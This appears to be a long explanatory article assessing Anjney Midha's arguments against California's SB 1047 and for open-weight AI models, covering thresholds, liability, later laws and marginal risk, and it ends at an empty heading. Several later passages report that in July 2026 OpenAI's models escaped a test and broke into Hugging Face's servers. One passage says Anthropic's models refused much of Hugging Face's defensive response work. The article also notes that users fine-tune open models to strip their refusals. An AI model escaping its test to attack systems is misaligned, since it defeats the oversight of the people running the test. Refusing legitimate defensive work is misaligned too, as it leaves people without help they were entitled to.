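# Anjney Midha's Defense of Open-Weight AI Against Frontier Licensing Rules

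## Who is Anjney Midha, and what rules was he opposing?

Anjney Midha is a venture investor and entrepreneur in California who became one of the more visible critics of laws on how companies build large AI models. In July 2023 he became a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. He now runs AMP, a company that buys computing power and shares it among AI developers. In 2024 he campaigned against Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. He argued that the law should target people who misuse models and leave developers alone, especially those who give their models away.

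### Career

Midha started in machine learning as a bioinformatics graduate student at Stanford, then dropped out to join the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, where he founded an investing program called Edge, as Casado recounts in *Anjney Midha* (2023), a16z's announcement of his hiring. He later co-founded and ran Ubiquity6, which worked on computer vision and multiplayer software. The chat platform Discord bought Ubiquity6 in 2021 and made Midha its vice president of platform ecosystem, in charge of products for outside developers. There he launched the partnership with Midjourney, whose image generator reached its users through Discord. On July 25, 2023, a16z announced that he was joining to lead its AI investing. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz doubles down on AI with new general partner* (2023) placed the hire in the context of a rush of venture firms into AI.

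Midha left his job as a general partner at a16z around the turn of 2026, though the exact date is unclear. Katie Roof reported in The Information that he told the firm's staff he was setting up AMP as an outside venture. Roof wrote that he had joined two years earlier, which puts the announcement in the second half of 2025. AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026) gives January 2026 as the founding date of its public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. By April 14, 2026, the notes to a podcast interview, 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), described the general partnership as his previous job. He kept a tie to the firm, whose undated biography of him, a16z's *Anjney Midha*, lists him as a Venture Partner, a title that investment firms often give to part-time affiliates. The firm also invested in AMP, which has raised more than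 $1.3 billion according to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

In *The Spinodal Moment*, an October 2026 interview for the Stanford Review, Murawczyk (2026) introduced Midha as AMP's founder and a visiting scientist in Stanford's applied physics department. Midha said he spends three days a week at Periodic Labs, a startup looking for a room-temperature superconductor. In April 2026, 20VC listed him on seven boards: Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Sesame, LMArena, OpenRouter, Luma AI and Periodic Labs. That is the latest dated listing of his Mistral seat, so it is safest to assume he held the seat only as of that month. His business tie to Mistral continued at least into May, when AMP named Mistral and Black Forest Labs among its founding members.

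### What he stands to gain

Mistral, a French developer, and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models, keep some of their models private and release others as open weights, meaning anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. Andreessen Horowitz invested in both companies, and general partners usually take a share of their funds' profits. Mistral was worth about $2 billion when Andreessen Horowitz led its funding round in December 2023. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (2026) reported a round that left it worth more than €20 billion. A law that made developers hesitate to publish weights would have hurt companies like these. SB 1047 probably would not have hurt Mistral immediately, because none of the models it had released by mid-2024 was likely big enough for the bill to cover.

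Midha was an early personal investor in Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and does not publish their weights. Free, downloadable models compete with Claude, so a rule that discouraged open releases might have helped Anthropic and, through it, Midha. But SB 1047 would have applied to Anthropic too, and its defeat spared the company some audits and paperwork. Midha therefore stood to both gain and lose from the bill, and outsiders can't work out the net effect without knowing the size of each of his holdings.

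Interests are also poor predictors of positions in this dispute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell closed models and expected to fall under the bill. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Kohler (2024) reported that Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the amendments the company had requested.

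Midha's investments can show readers which of his claims to check, though they don't make his arguments true or false. When he reports what startup founders tell him in private, readers have only his word and some reason to discount it. He may also leave out facts that hurt his companies, which is harder to spot than a false statement. But when he says that SB 1047 contained a certain duty, anyone can check the bill, regardless of who profits.

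### Open weights, training compute and the kinds of rule

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A company that keeps this file on its own servers can monitor what customers ask for, refuse some requests, and switch the model off. It permanently loses those powers if it publishes the file, because it cannot recall the copies. Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for example to teach it Swahili or to remove the refusals its developer put in. Midha, like most of the industry, calls models with published weights "open source," though stricter users of the term also expect the training code and detailed information about the data, which few developers publish.

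Lawmakers wanted to single out the most capable models before anyone had tested them, so they used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest prominent open-weight model of July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on roughly 15.6 trillion word fragments, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in both the federal and the Californian rules was 10^26 FLOP, about 2.6 times that amount. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 sustains perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold would take around 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

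The legal requirements for a developer above the threshold can differ a great deal. Under frontier licensing, a developer needs the government's permission to train or release a model, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a drug. A reporting duty only requires the developer to tell the government what it is doing, and gives the government no veto. Under liability, a court decides after someone has been harmed whether the developer must pay. Some of that liability already exists. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, pointed out that ordinary tort law requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others.

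In this debate, "model-layer regulation" means rules that bind a model's developer rather than those who deploy or misuse it. The effect on an open-weight developer depends on the type of rule. Reporting takes some staff time, while a license requirement can stop a release. Liability for what strangers do with the weights creates a risthat the developer can no longer manage by changing the model, because it doesn't control the copies already released.

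### The federal proposals of 2023

Licensing itself was under discussion in Washington the year before SB 1047. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain scale of capability. He added that the rule should not slow down smaller startups or open-source projects. Midha joined a16z ten weeks later.

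Congress never created the agency, and Altman moved away from the idea. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required less than a license. Kohler reported that OpenAI argued the federal government should handle national security risks. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

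In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework that would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license from it. The framework would also have required companies to report incidents and allowed people harmed by AI systems to sue. It was an outline for legislation, and Congress did not enact it. In September 2025, the same two senators introduced a bill that would have required developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing.

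President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 took effect without Congress and was the mildest of these measures. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on strategic industries, to make companies report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to describe how they protected the weights from theft and share their safety test results, but they did not need permission to train or release a model. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, but by then California lawmakers had also used the 10^26 threshold.

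### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act in February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21.

In its final form, the bill applied to "covered models," meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harms." These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage.

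Developers had to do most of the work before releasing a model. They had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy, and build in a way to shut the model down. They then had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and put safeguards in place. After release, they had to review the protocol and undergo an outside audit every year, and notify the state of safety incidents. Kohler also lists provisions that get less attention: operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who might be training a covered model, employees who raised concerns got legal protection, and the state was to plan a public computing cluster for researchers.

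Legislators amended the bill on June 5, June 20, July 3 and August 19, while people were still arguing about it, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The June amendments mattered most for open weights. The February version had also covered models that used less compute but could match the performance of a 10^26 model, so cheaper models might have come under it as training methods improved. The June text added the $100 million floor. It also limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. Without that limit, a company that had published its weights could hardly have complied, because it could not shut down copies on other people's computers.

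Midha's best-known attacks on the bill came after these changes. He published op-eds in the San Francisco Examiner on July 20 and the Financial Times on July 25, and made the same case in interviews and on podcasts. He does not appear to have testified before any legislature. The bill changed again before it reached the governor, so it is fairer to judge his July arguments against the version he had at the time.

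The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 3 on August 15, on condition of another large set of changes:

- Developers now owed "reasonable care," the familiar standard of tort law, where earlier drafts had demanded "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.
- Criminal penalties for perjury, which had hung over developers' safety statements to the state, disappeared.
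- So did a planned new state division to oversee frontier models. The attorney general took over enforcement, and a nine-member board was to help keep the definition of a covered model up to date.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to people or property.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model owed nothing under the bill.

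Some safety advocates complained that the amendments had weakened the bill. Kohler and Klaus thought the new standard mainly spelled out the steps for meeting an obligation developers already had.

SB 1047 never required a license. Its closest equivalent was a ban on releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, together with the attorney general's power to seek an injunction. The developer made the initial judgment about that risk and did not need approval before release. The word "licensing" fits what Altman, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, but it applies to SB 1047 only as loose shorthand for the worry that heavy enough duties would deter open releases as effectively as a refused permit. An argument against licensing therefore counts against the bill only if that worry was justified.

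Both houses passed the final text in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, endorsing its safety aims but asking for a different approach.

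## What did he say was wrong with SB 1047, and was he right?

Midha had four main complaints about SB 1047, all of which appear in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview that a16z published on June 19. He thought the bill's compute threshold would soon be out of date and that nobody had defined its $100 million cost test. He also thought the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse, and that it would favor large companies while startups left California.

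The interview, Midha and Harris's *California's Senate Bill 1047* (2024), is an edited podcast transcript that a16z posted on June 6. Legislators had rewritten much of the bill the day before, so some of Midha's criticisms fit the spring version better than the version current when the interview appeared.

Senator Wiener answered on July 1 with an open letter to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator, titled *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). On August 2, a16z (2024) sent him a 14-page reply signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

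### The compute threshold

Midha argued that algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, so models trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP would soon match a 2024 model trained with that much. He concluded that the threshold would quickly apply to small developers. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow for a fixed threshold. If a better algorithm produces the same abilities with 10^25 FLOP, the model falls below the threshold and its developer has no obligations, so the law ends up covering too few dangerous models.

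His conclusion did fit the bill as it stood before June 5, which also covered cheaper models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The June 5 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) dropped that test and added the $100 million minimum. The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought the change severely weakened the bill.

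Cheaper hardware has a different effect, since it lets more developers afford 10^26 FLOP. But the $100 million minimum offset this. Take the run of about 69 million chip-hours that reaches 10^26 FLOP on chips like the H100:

- At $2 per chip-hour it costs $139 million, and the bill applies.
- At $1 per chip-hour it costs $69 million, and the model escapes.

Once the price falls below $1.44 per chip-hour, the dollar test determines who is covered, and the amount of computing a developer can use without any duties rises as prices fall further.

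The bill would have covered more models only as companies spent more on training. In its August letter, a16z predicted that this would happen because training compute was growing about fourfold a year and many startups had raised well over $100 million. But the money a startup raises is not the cost of one training run, and a company that can spend $100 million on computing for a single model is not small in the usual sense. a16z also counted three existing models as having passed a lower threshold in the bill, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no covered model existed yet.

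The interviewer suggested to Midha that the Apple Macintosh G4 of the 1990s had enough computing power to count as a national security threat under the bill. Midha called it a great example, but the bill's threshold was a total of 10^26 operations, not a speed. The G4 performed about 10^9 operations per second, so it would have needed 10^17 seconds, or roughly three billion years, to reach that total. The comparison probably comes from the American export controls of that decade, which restricted computers by their speed and which a16z cited in August. Those limits became outdated as chips got faster, whereas a faster chip reaches 10^26 operations sooner without changing the total required. An iPhone 14, at 15.8 trillion operations per second, would still need about 200,000 years.

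Wiener told the firms he understood their worry about a fixed number, and pointed out that a state agency could change the 10^26 figure from 2027. The agency could not change the $100 million figure, which would rise only with inflation. A dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would therefore have stayed outside the bill regardless of what the agency did. Midha was right that the threshold would become outdated, but mostly wrong about who would be harmed.

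### The $100 million test

Midha asked whether the $100 million included the cost of data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs or the human feedback used to shape a model's behavior. He also asked whether a startup that fine-tuned someone else's model had to add the cost of the original. He thought small teams would have to work out the answers with lawyers they couldn't afford.

The June 5 text had already settled much of this. It counted only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, not salaries or data, and left the developer to make a reasonable assessment of that cost. It used average cloud prices, so a private discount from a cloud company made no difference. By July 3 the bill also had a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning, so the cost of the original model did not count toward a fine-tuned version.

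Midha had a point about earlier training runs. Developers often train in stages and abandon some attempts, and the bill did not specify which of these counted as part of the final model. That could have mattered to a company spending close to the bill's $100 million threshold, but not to a startup spending $5 million.

### Liability and jail

In Midha's account, developers had to prove that their models could not possibly be used for harm, which nobody can do. Early drafts of the bill came fairly close to requiring this. A developer that wanted an exemption from most of its duties had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. On June 5 legislators changed the wording to "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. The August letter made the fair complaint that developers still had no guidance on how much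 assurance was enough.

Two weeks later legislators switched to "reasonable care." Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained this in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those for similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer could meet this standard even if someone misused its model. The standard left some uncertainty because courts had not yet applied it to frontier AI. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* had already objected that the safety standards the bill relied on did not exist.

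Midha also warned that founders would risk jail. The bill did contain a criminal provision, which required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model would not qualify. Wiener was right, and Midha was wrong to suggest that a stranger's misuse could put a developer in prison. a16z's better argument was that officers would have to swear to judgments about uncertain risks. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

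The dispute over civil liability is harder to judge. Midha compared the bill to holding a carmaker liable for every accident in a car that its driver had modified. But the bill required the attorney general to show that a developer had failed in one of its own duties, so developers were not liable for every misuse. California law already holds manufacturers responsible for some modifications they could have foreseen, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the general duty of ordinary care among existing laws.

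Wiener relied heavily on that existing law. Anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer, he wrote, while SB 1047 allowed only the attorney general to sue, and only if a developer skipped its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. He was wrong that a catastrophe had to follow. Both the bill's text when he wrote and the California Legislature's revision two days later allowed civil penalties for violations that harmed nobody. The maximum was 10 percent of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a repeat, or about $14 million and $42 million for the $139 million run above. Only court orders, such as an order to shut a model down, required actual harm or an imminent threat.

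The August amendments extended the harm-or-threat condition to penalties against developers, which brought the bill closer to Wiener's description. a16z argued that existing liability was narrow because contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That is true, but it matters little for people killed or injured in an attack, who never signed a contract with the developer.

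### The worry that survived for open weights

Some of the open-source objections no longer applied after the bill was amended. One concerned the "kill switch," the duty to be able to shut a model down. In August a16z pointed out that one clause of the definition limited this duty to models under the developer's control, but another did not. The final text put the limit in both clauses. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. However, the bill placed its model-safety duties on "developers," defined as those who did the initial training or a very large amount of fine-tuning. The final version set a minimum cost of $10 million for that fine-tuning, which no agency could lower.

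The original developer, by contrast, had to take reasonable care before release that neither its model nor modified versions would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also had to test how people might alter the model, including by removing its safeguards. Read literally, the final definition of a modified version excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But this probably helped the developer little, since it was still responsible for harms that its own release materially enabled.

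Suppose two companies train equally capable models, and each finds that its model could help a skilled person make a biological weapon once its refusals are removed. One keeps its weights private and can argue that controlling customers' access amounts to reasonable care. The other wants to publish its weights, which would give up that control, so reasonable care might mean not publishing at all. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability for violations to users, so a disclaimer in an open-source license would not have helped.

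Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that critics feared companies like Meta would stop releasing weights, which would hurt the many startups that cannot afford to train their own models. After the August amendments, Brooks (2024) still made a similar argument in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. He had an interest in the outcome because he ran public policy at Stability AI, which releases open models.

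Supporters thought the amendments had largely dealt with the problem, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Some also accepted that a few models should stay closed. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2024) wrote in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers* that he had always supported open source but did not think it was good in every circumstance. His defense is more candid than Wiener's assurance that the bill did nothing to stifle open-source development. The bill did not ban open weights, but it would have made releasing them legally risky for any model dangerous enough to fail its tests. Midha's objection is strongest for those models, and how much it should count depends on how soon they arrive and how much harm their release would add.

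### Regulatory capture and relocation

Midha called the bill "blatant regulatory capture," meaning that large companies would use it to shut out smaller rivals. That seems unlikely, because Meta, Microsoft and Google were among its opponents, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI also opposed it, and its sponsors were three advocacy groups. But more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against the bill, so Midha was right about the mood in his own circle. Academics were split. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

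A law can still help big companies that lobby against it, since the paperwork costs them a smaller share of their revenue. But SB 1047's $100 million minimum exempted most small companies. The bill would more plausibly have hurt startups indirectly, if a company like Meta stopped releasing free models.

Midha also said founders felt blindsided. Wiener had published a detailed outline in September 2023, five months before he introduced the bill, and wrote that Y Combinator was among the first groups he approached. He acknowledged that a16z joined the discussion later.

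Wiener argued that developers would gain nothing by leaving California, because the bill applied to any developer doing business there. He compared it to the state's privacy law, which has an explicit "doing business" test. SB 1047 had no such test, as a16z correctly pointed out. A court would probably still have applied the bill to a Texas company selling access to Californians, since states routinely regulate products sold within their borders. It is less clear whether a court would have applied it to a company in Paris that posted weights online for anyone to download.

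The August letter also gave some evidence that companies might respond by withholding products instead of leaving. Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its rules. Companies may find it easier to withhold a product from a place than to move out of it, in which case Californians would have lost access to some products but the state would have kept its startups.

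### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, largely agreed with Midha and shared his dislike of rules based on a model's size and cost. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them. He also worried about curtailing innovation and wanted severe consequences for "bad actors."

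But Newsom drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the problem with thresholds. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be at least as dangerous as large ones and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, which is a reason to regulate more models. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, called for "proactive guardrails," and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. Midha had dismissed the catastrophic risks as largely science fiction and wanted "zero liability at the model layer." Newsom did not mention open source, regulatory capture or developers' liability for other people's misuse in his message.

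### What came back in 2025

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. It took effect in January 2026. The law kept the 10^26 threshold and many of the disclosure requirements, but dropped most of what Midha had attacked.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Money test | Over $100 million in training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heaviest duties |
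| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for the larger companies |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10 to 30 percent of training compute cost | $1 million per violation |

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. The law also protected whistleblowers less than supporters advertised, because late amendments narrowed who qualified, as *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found.

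New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had SB 1047's $100 million test and banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and made the law similar to SB 53. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

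Midha predicted that a California law would spread to other states, and New York's law partly supports him. His larger prediction, that startups would flee and open-source research would be crushed, remains untested because he expected liability for downstream misuse to cause that harm, and neither state enacted SB 1047's version of it. The two laws count against his broader view that any rule on models themselves must burden small developers, because a revenue test exempts most of them.

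OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). A large company asking for stricter rules looks more like the capture Midha feared than anything in 2024 did, though an embarrassing accident is also a good reason to ask. By mid-September Newsom had signed further bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

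*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open-source developers have had some success persuading California legislators to change recent bills that assumed a single company controls a product after release. The same mistaken assumption in SB 1047 troubled open-weight developers. Legislators fixed it in the recent bills without giving up their safety aims. Slater adds that winning such changes takes legal and technical expertise, which many small projects lack.

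## Do open weights make AI safer and fairer?

Midha's worry that SB 1047 would discourage open-weight releases matters only if those releases do some good. He described most of the benefits in a post he wrote with two colleagues to announce a16z's investment in Mistral in December 2023, and in *Sovereign AI*, an interview he recorded with The Cognitive Revolution in June 2025. He argues that outsiders who examine a model find flaws its developer missed, that users who hold the weights control the model and pay less for it, and that startups can build on a model they could not afford to train. As a result, he argues, a few big companies have less power over AI.

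### Finding flaws

The investment post compared Mistral's models with Linux and other open-source software. Midha and his co-authors argued that no single team can catch every bug, so communities build software that is "cheaper, faster, and safer."

In open-source software, a stranger can read the code, find the faulty line and propose a correction. The maintainers check it and publish a new version for users to install. Most of this doesn't carry over to a trained model. Nobody can read billions of weights as instructions, so testers find most flaws by running the model and looking at its answers, which they can also do with a closed model. To fix a flaw, the developer has to train the model further, rather than correct a line, and publish a new file. Anyone who prefers the old file can keep it.

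Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal activity while it works, retrain it to see what changes, and run any test they like without asking the developer. But outsiders also use this freedom to make models less safe. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Their longer report, *Beyond the Binary* (2025), adds that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

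Outsiders also rarely learn what went into a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the usual definition of open source. Even Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, seems to doubt that outsiders would catch a hidden flaw. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Stock warned businesses against Chinese open models in October 2026, partly because someone could tune a model to leak a company's secrets. Businesses would have little reason to worry about this if outsiders reliably found such behavior.

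The investment post also praised Mistral's models for "less restrictive filtering." "Safer" in the post probably meant more reliable software, which is different from being hard to misuse.

### Control, cost and power

Midha's argument about control is much stronger. In the 2025 interview, he said users with direct access to the weights can customize a model far more than users without it. He gave the example of Hindi, his native language, which he said ChatGPT speaks like an American tourist. A local company could train an open model to speak it like a native, without paying for the expensive first stage of training.

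Two events in 2026 supported his position. Nolan reported that in June a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. No government could have done that to a model already running on customers' own computers. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

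Open models are usually cheaper, too. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a widely used index of ability, at 60 percent of the price. One exception is Mistral's latest model, Mistral Large 4, whose preview version cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. It is also too big for most people to run themselves. Even the compressed version needs four of Nvidia's top server chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most users will therefore rent it from a company that has the chips, although they can choose which one.

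To show how startups benefit, Midha pointed in 2024 to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google published and OpenAI built on. Because Google published a method rather than model weights, this example supports open research more than open weights. His example of startups fine-tuning models from Mistral and Meta is better, since most of those startups could not have trained comparable models themselves.

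Open weights spread the use of AI more than the ability to build it. Midha said in 2025 that only five or six teams could do the first stage of training at the frontier. If one of them stops releasing weights, its users keep the old model and gradually fall behind. The fairness argument therefore depends on a handful of companies continuing to give away models they could sell.

### Has Mistral stayed open?

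Mistral is a good test because the investment post described it as dedicated to bringing open-source models to the world. Its main releases show that it closed its best models early on and later opened them again.

| Date | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Open weights, free for any use |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Open weights, free for any use |
| December 2023 | Mistral Medium | Weights kept private |
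| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Weights kept private |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Open weights for research, paid license for business |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Weights kept private |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Open weights, free for any use |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Preview on Mistral's servers, then open weights |

Midha, who sat on Mistral's board, praised the company in June 2024 for releasing its weights. He didn't mention that it was keeping its best model private at the time. But Mistral didn't withdraw its earlier open models during that period, and anyone who had downloaded Mixtral could keep using it.

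Mistral now has a commercial reason to be open. Stock told Fortune that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity," because they worry that a supplier could cut off access to a closed model. Mistral also uses openness to compete with American companies whose models are better. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mistral Large 4 scored 41 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Mistral's incentive might change if it caught up, and it has no obligation to publish its next model.

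### Security, safety and neutral tools

Midha argued that lawmakers had confused two kinds of danger. He used "AI security" to mean familiar attacks, such as targeted phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, which AI lets criminals carry out faster and on a larger scale. He used "AI safety" to mean fears he called largely science fiction, such as models that "autonomously go rogue" and produce weapons of mass destruction. He wanted governments to spend more on defensive AI and to pursue the people behind the attacks.

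Biological weapons don't fit neatly into this scheme. The usual worry is that a person will use a model to make one, which is the kind of malicious misuse Midha says he wants the law to target. He mentions such weapons only in connection with rogue machines, and so avoids the more plausible danger.

He also argued that models are neutral, no different from databases. Mensch had made a similar argument on Midha's podcast in December 2023, in the episode *Safety in Numbers*. Mensch said that a language model is like a programming language and that there is no point in regulating a mathematical tool, in a passage that a16z reprinted in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (2024).

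The same model can help a nurse and a thief, but governments regulate many things with good and bad uses, including explosives and dangerous germs, according to how much harm they make possible. Midha's own later remarks are also hard to reconcile with his comparison of models to databases. In the 2025 interview, he described models as "cultural infrastructure" with values they acquire in training, and said countries should care whose values those are, a concern people don't usually have about databases.

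In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Databases don't do this, so the comparison between AI models and databases now looks even weaker.

This doesn't refute Midha's literal prediction, which was about weapons of mass destruction. He can also fairly say that breaking into servers is a familiar kind of attack. But he expected a malicious person to be behind each attack. This one grew out of a test, so a law aimed only at malicious users would probably have had no one to punish.

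The break-in is also a problem for defenders of closed models, since OpenAI sells mostly closed ones. Keeping weights private doesn't by itself make a model behave well. It only lets the developer restrict the model later, which the developer can't do once it has published the weights.

### What a developer gives up

Safety advocates base their main argument on that loss of control. Suppose a developer learns three months after release that its model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the model is closed, the developer can block those requests, ban the users who made them, search its records for earlier attempts, or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this if the weights are public.

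A closed developer can therefore recover from a mistake after release, while an open developer has to judge the risks correctly beforehand. That judgment has to cover what people will do with the model later, since better tools and further training can bring out abilities that nobody saw in testing. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that open models had not yet caused widespread catastrophe, but warned against treating that as proof of safety. The record is reassuring about the models people have already used, but it is much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

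One possible answer is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Further training can undo a model's refusals, but whoever does this would still have to teach it any dangerous knowledge it never learned. Developers can also try to erase such knowledge after training, a technique called machine unlearning. Özcan and colleagues considered it promising, but noted that researchers have criticized it and similar safeguards for weakening useful abilities or being too easy to get around.

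Hacking is probably a hard case for either method, because it draws heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Biology may be easier, since an attacker there needs more specialized facts.

Mistral instead trained Large 4 to tell attackers from defenders. It reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious requests across three sets of test prompts, more than any other open model the company measured. Those refusals are useful against casual users, but a determined user can download the weights and train the model to stop refusing.

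### Compared with what?

Both sides of the debate appeal to marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or another downloadable model, withholding a new model protects nobody. Midha relied on this idea when he said AI speeds up attacks but leaves the basic methods the same.

He used it again in 2025, when he said that American labs could not stop China from stealing their weights. If he is right, keeping a model closed gives little protection against a powerful government. But a government that steals a model has good reason not to share it, so closed weights can still keep the model away from small criminal groups and lone attackers, who are most likely to need its help.

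Safety advocates like the concept because it gives developers something specific to measure, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. OpenAI made a similar comparison before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues called this standard "a moving target" because every release changes what counts as already available.

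Suppose ten companies release models in turn, and each model raises an amateur's chance of completing some dangerous task by two percentage points over the previous one. Each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet together they have raised the amateur's chance by 20 points. A fixed limit on the total would prevent this, but it would penalize whichever company reached it first, even if its competitors were about to do the same.

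Supporters of open weights should apply the same test to the benefits. Hugging Face's staff found an open model to help them in July because Z.ai had already published one. If equally good models are already available to download, one more release adds little danger but also little help for defenders. The added danger and help both become large when a company publishes a model clearly better than those already available, and the two sides' real disagreement is about that case.

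### The July 2026 letter

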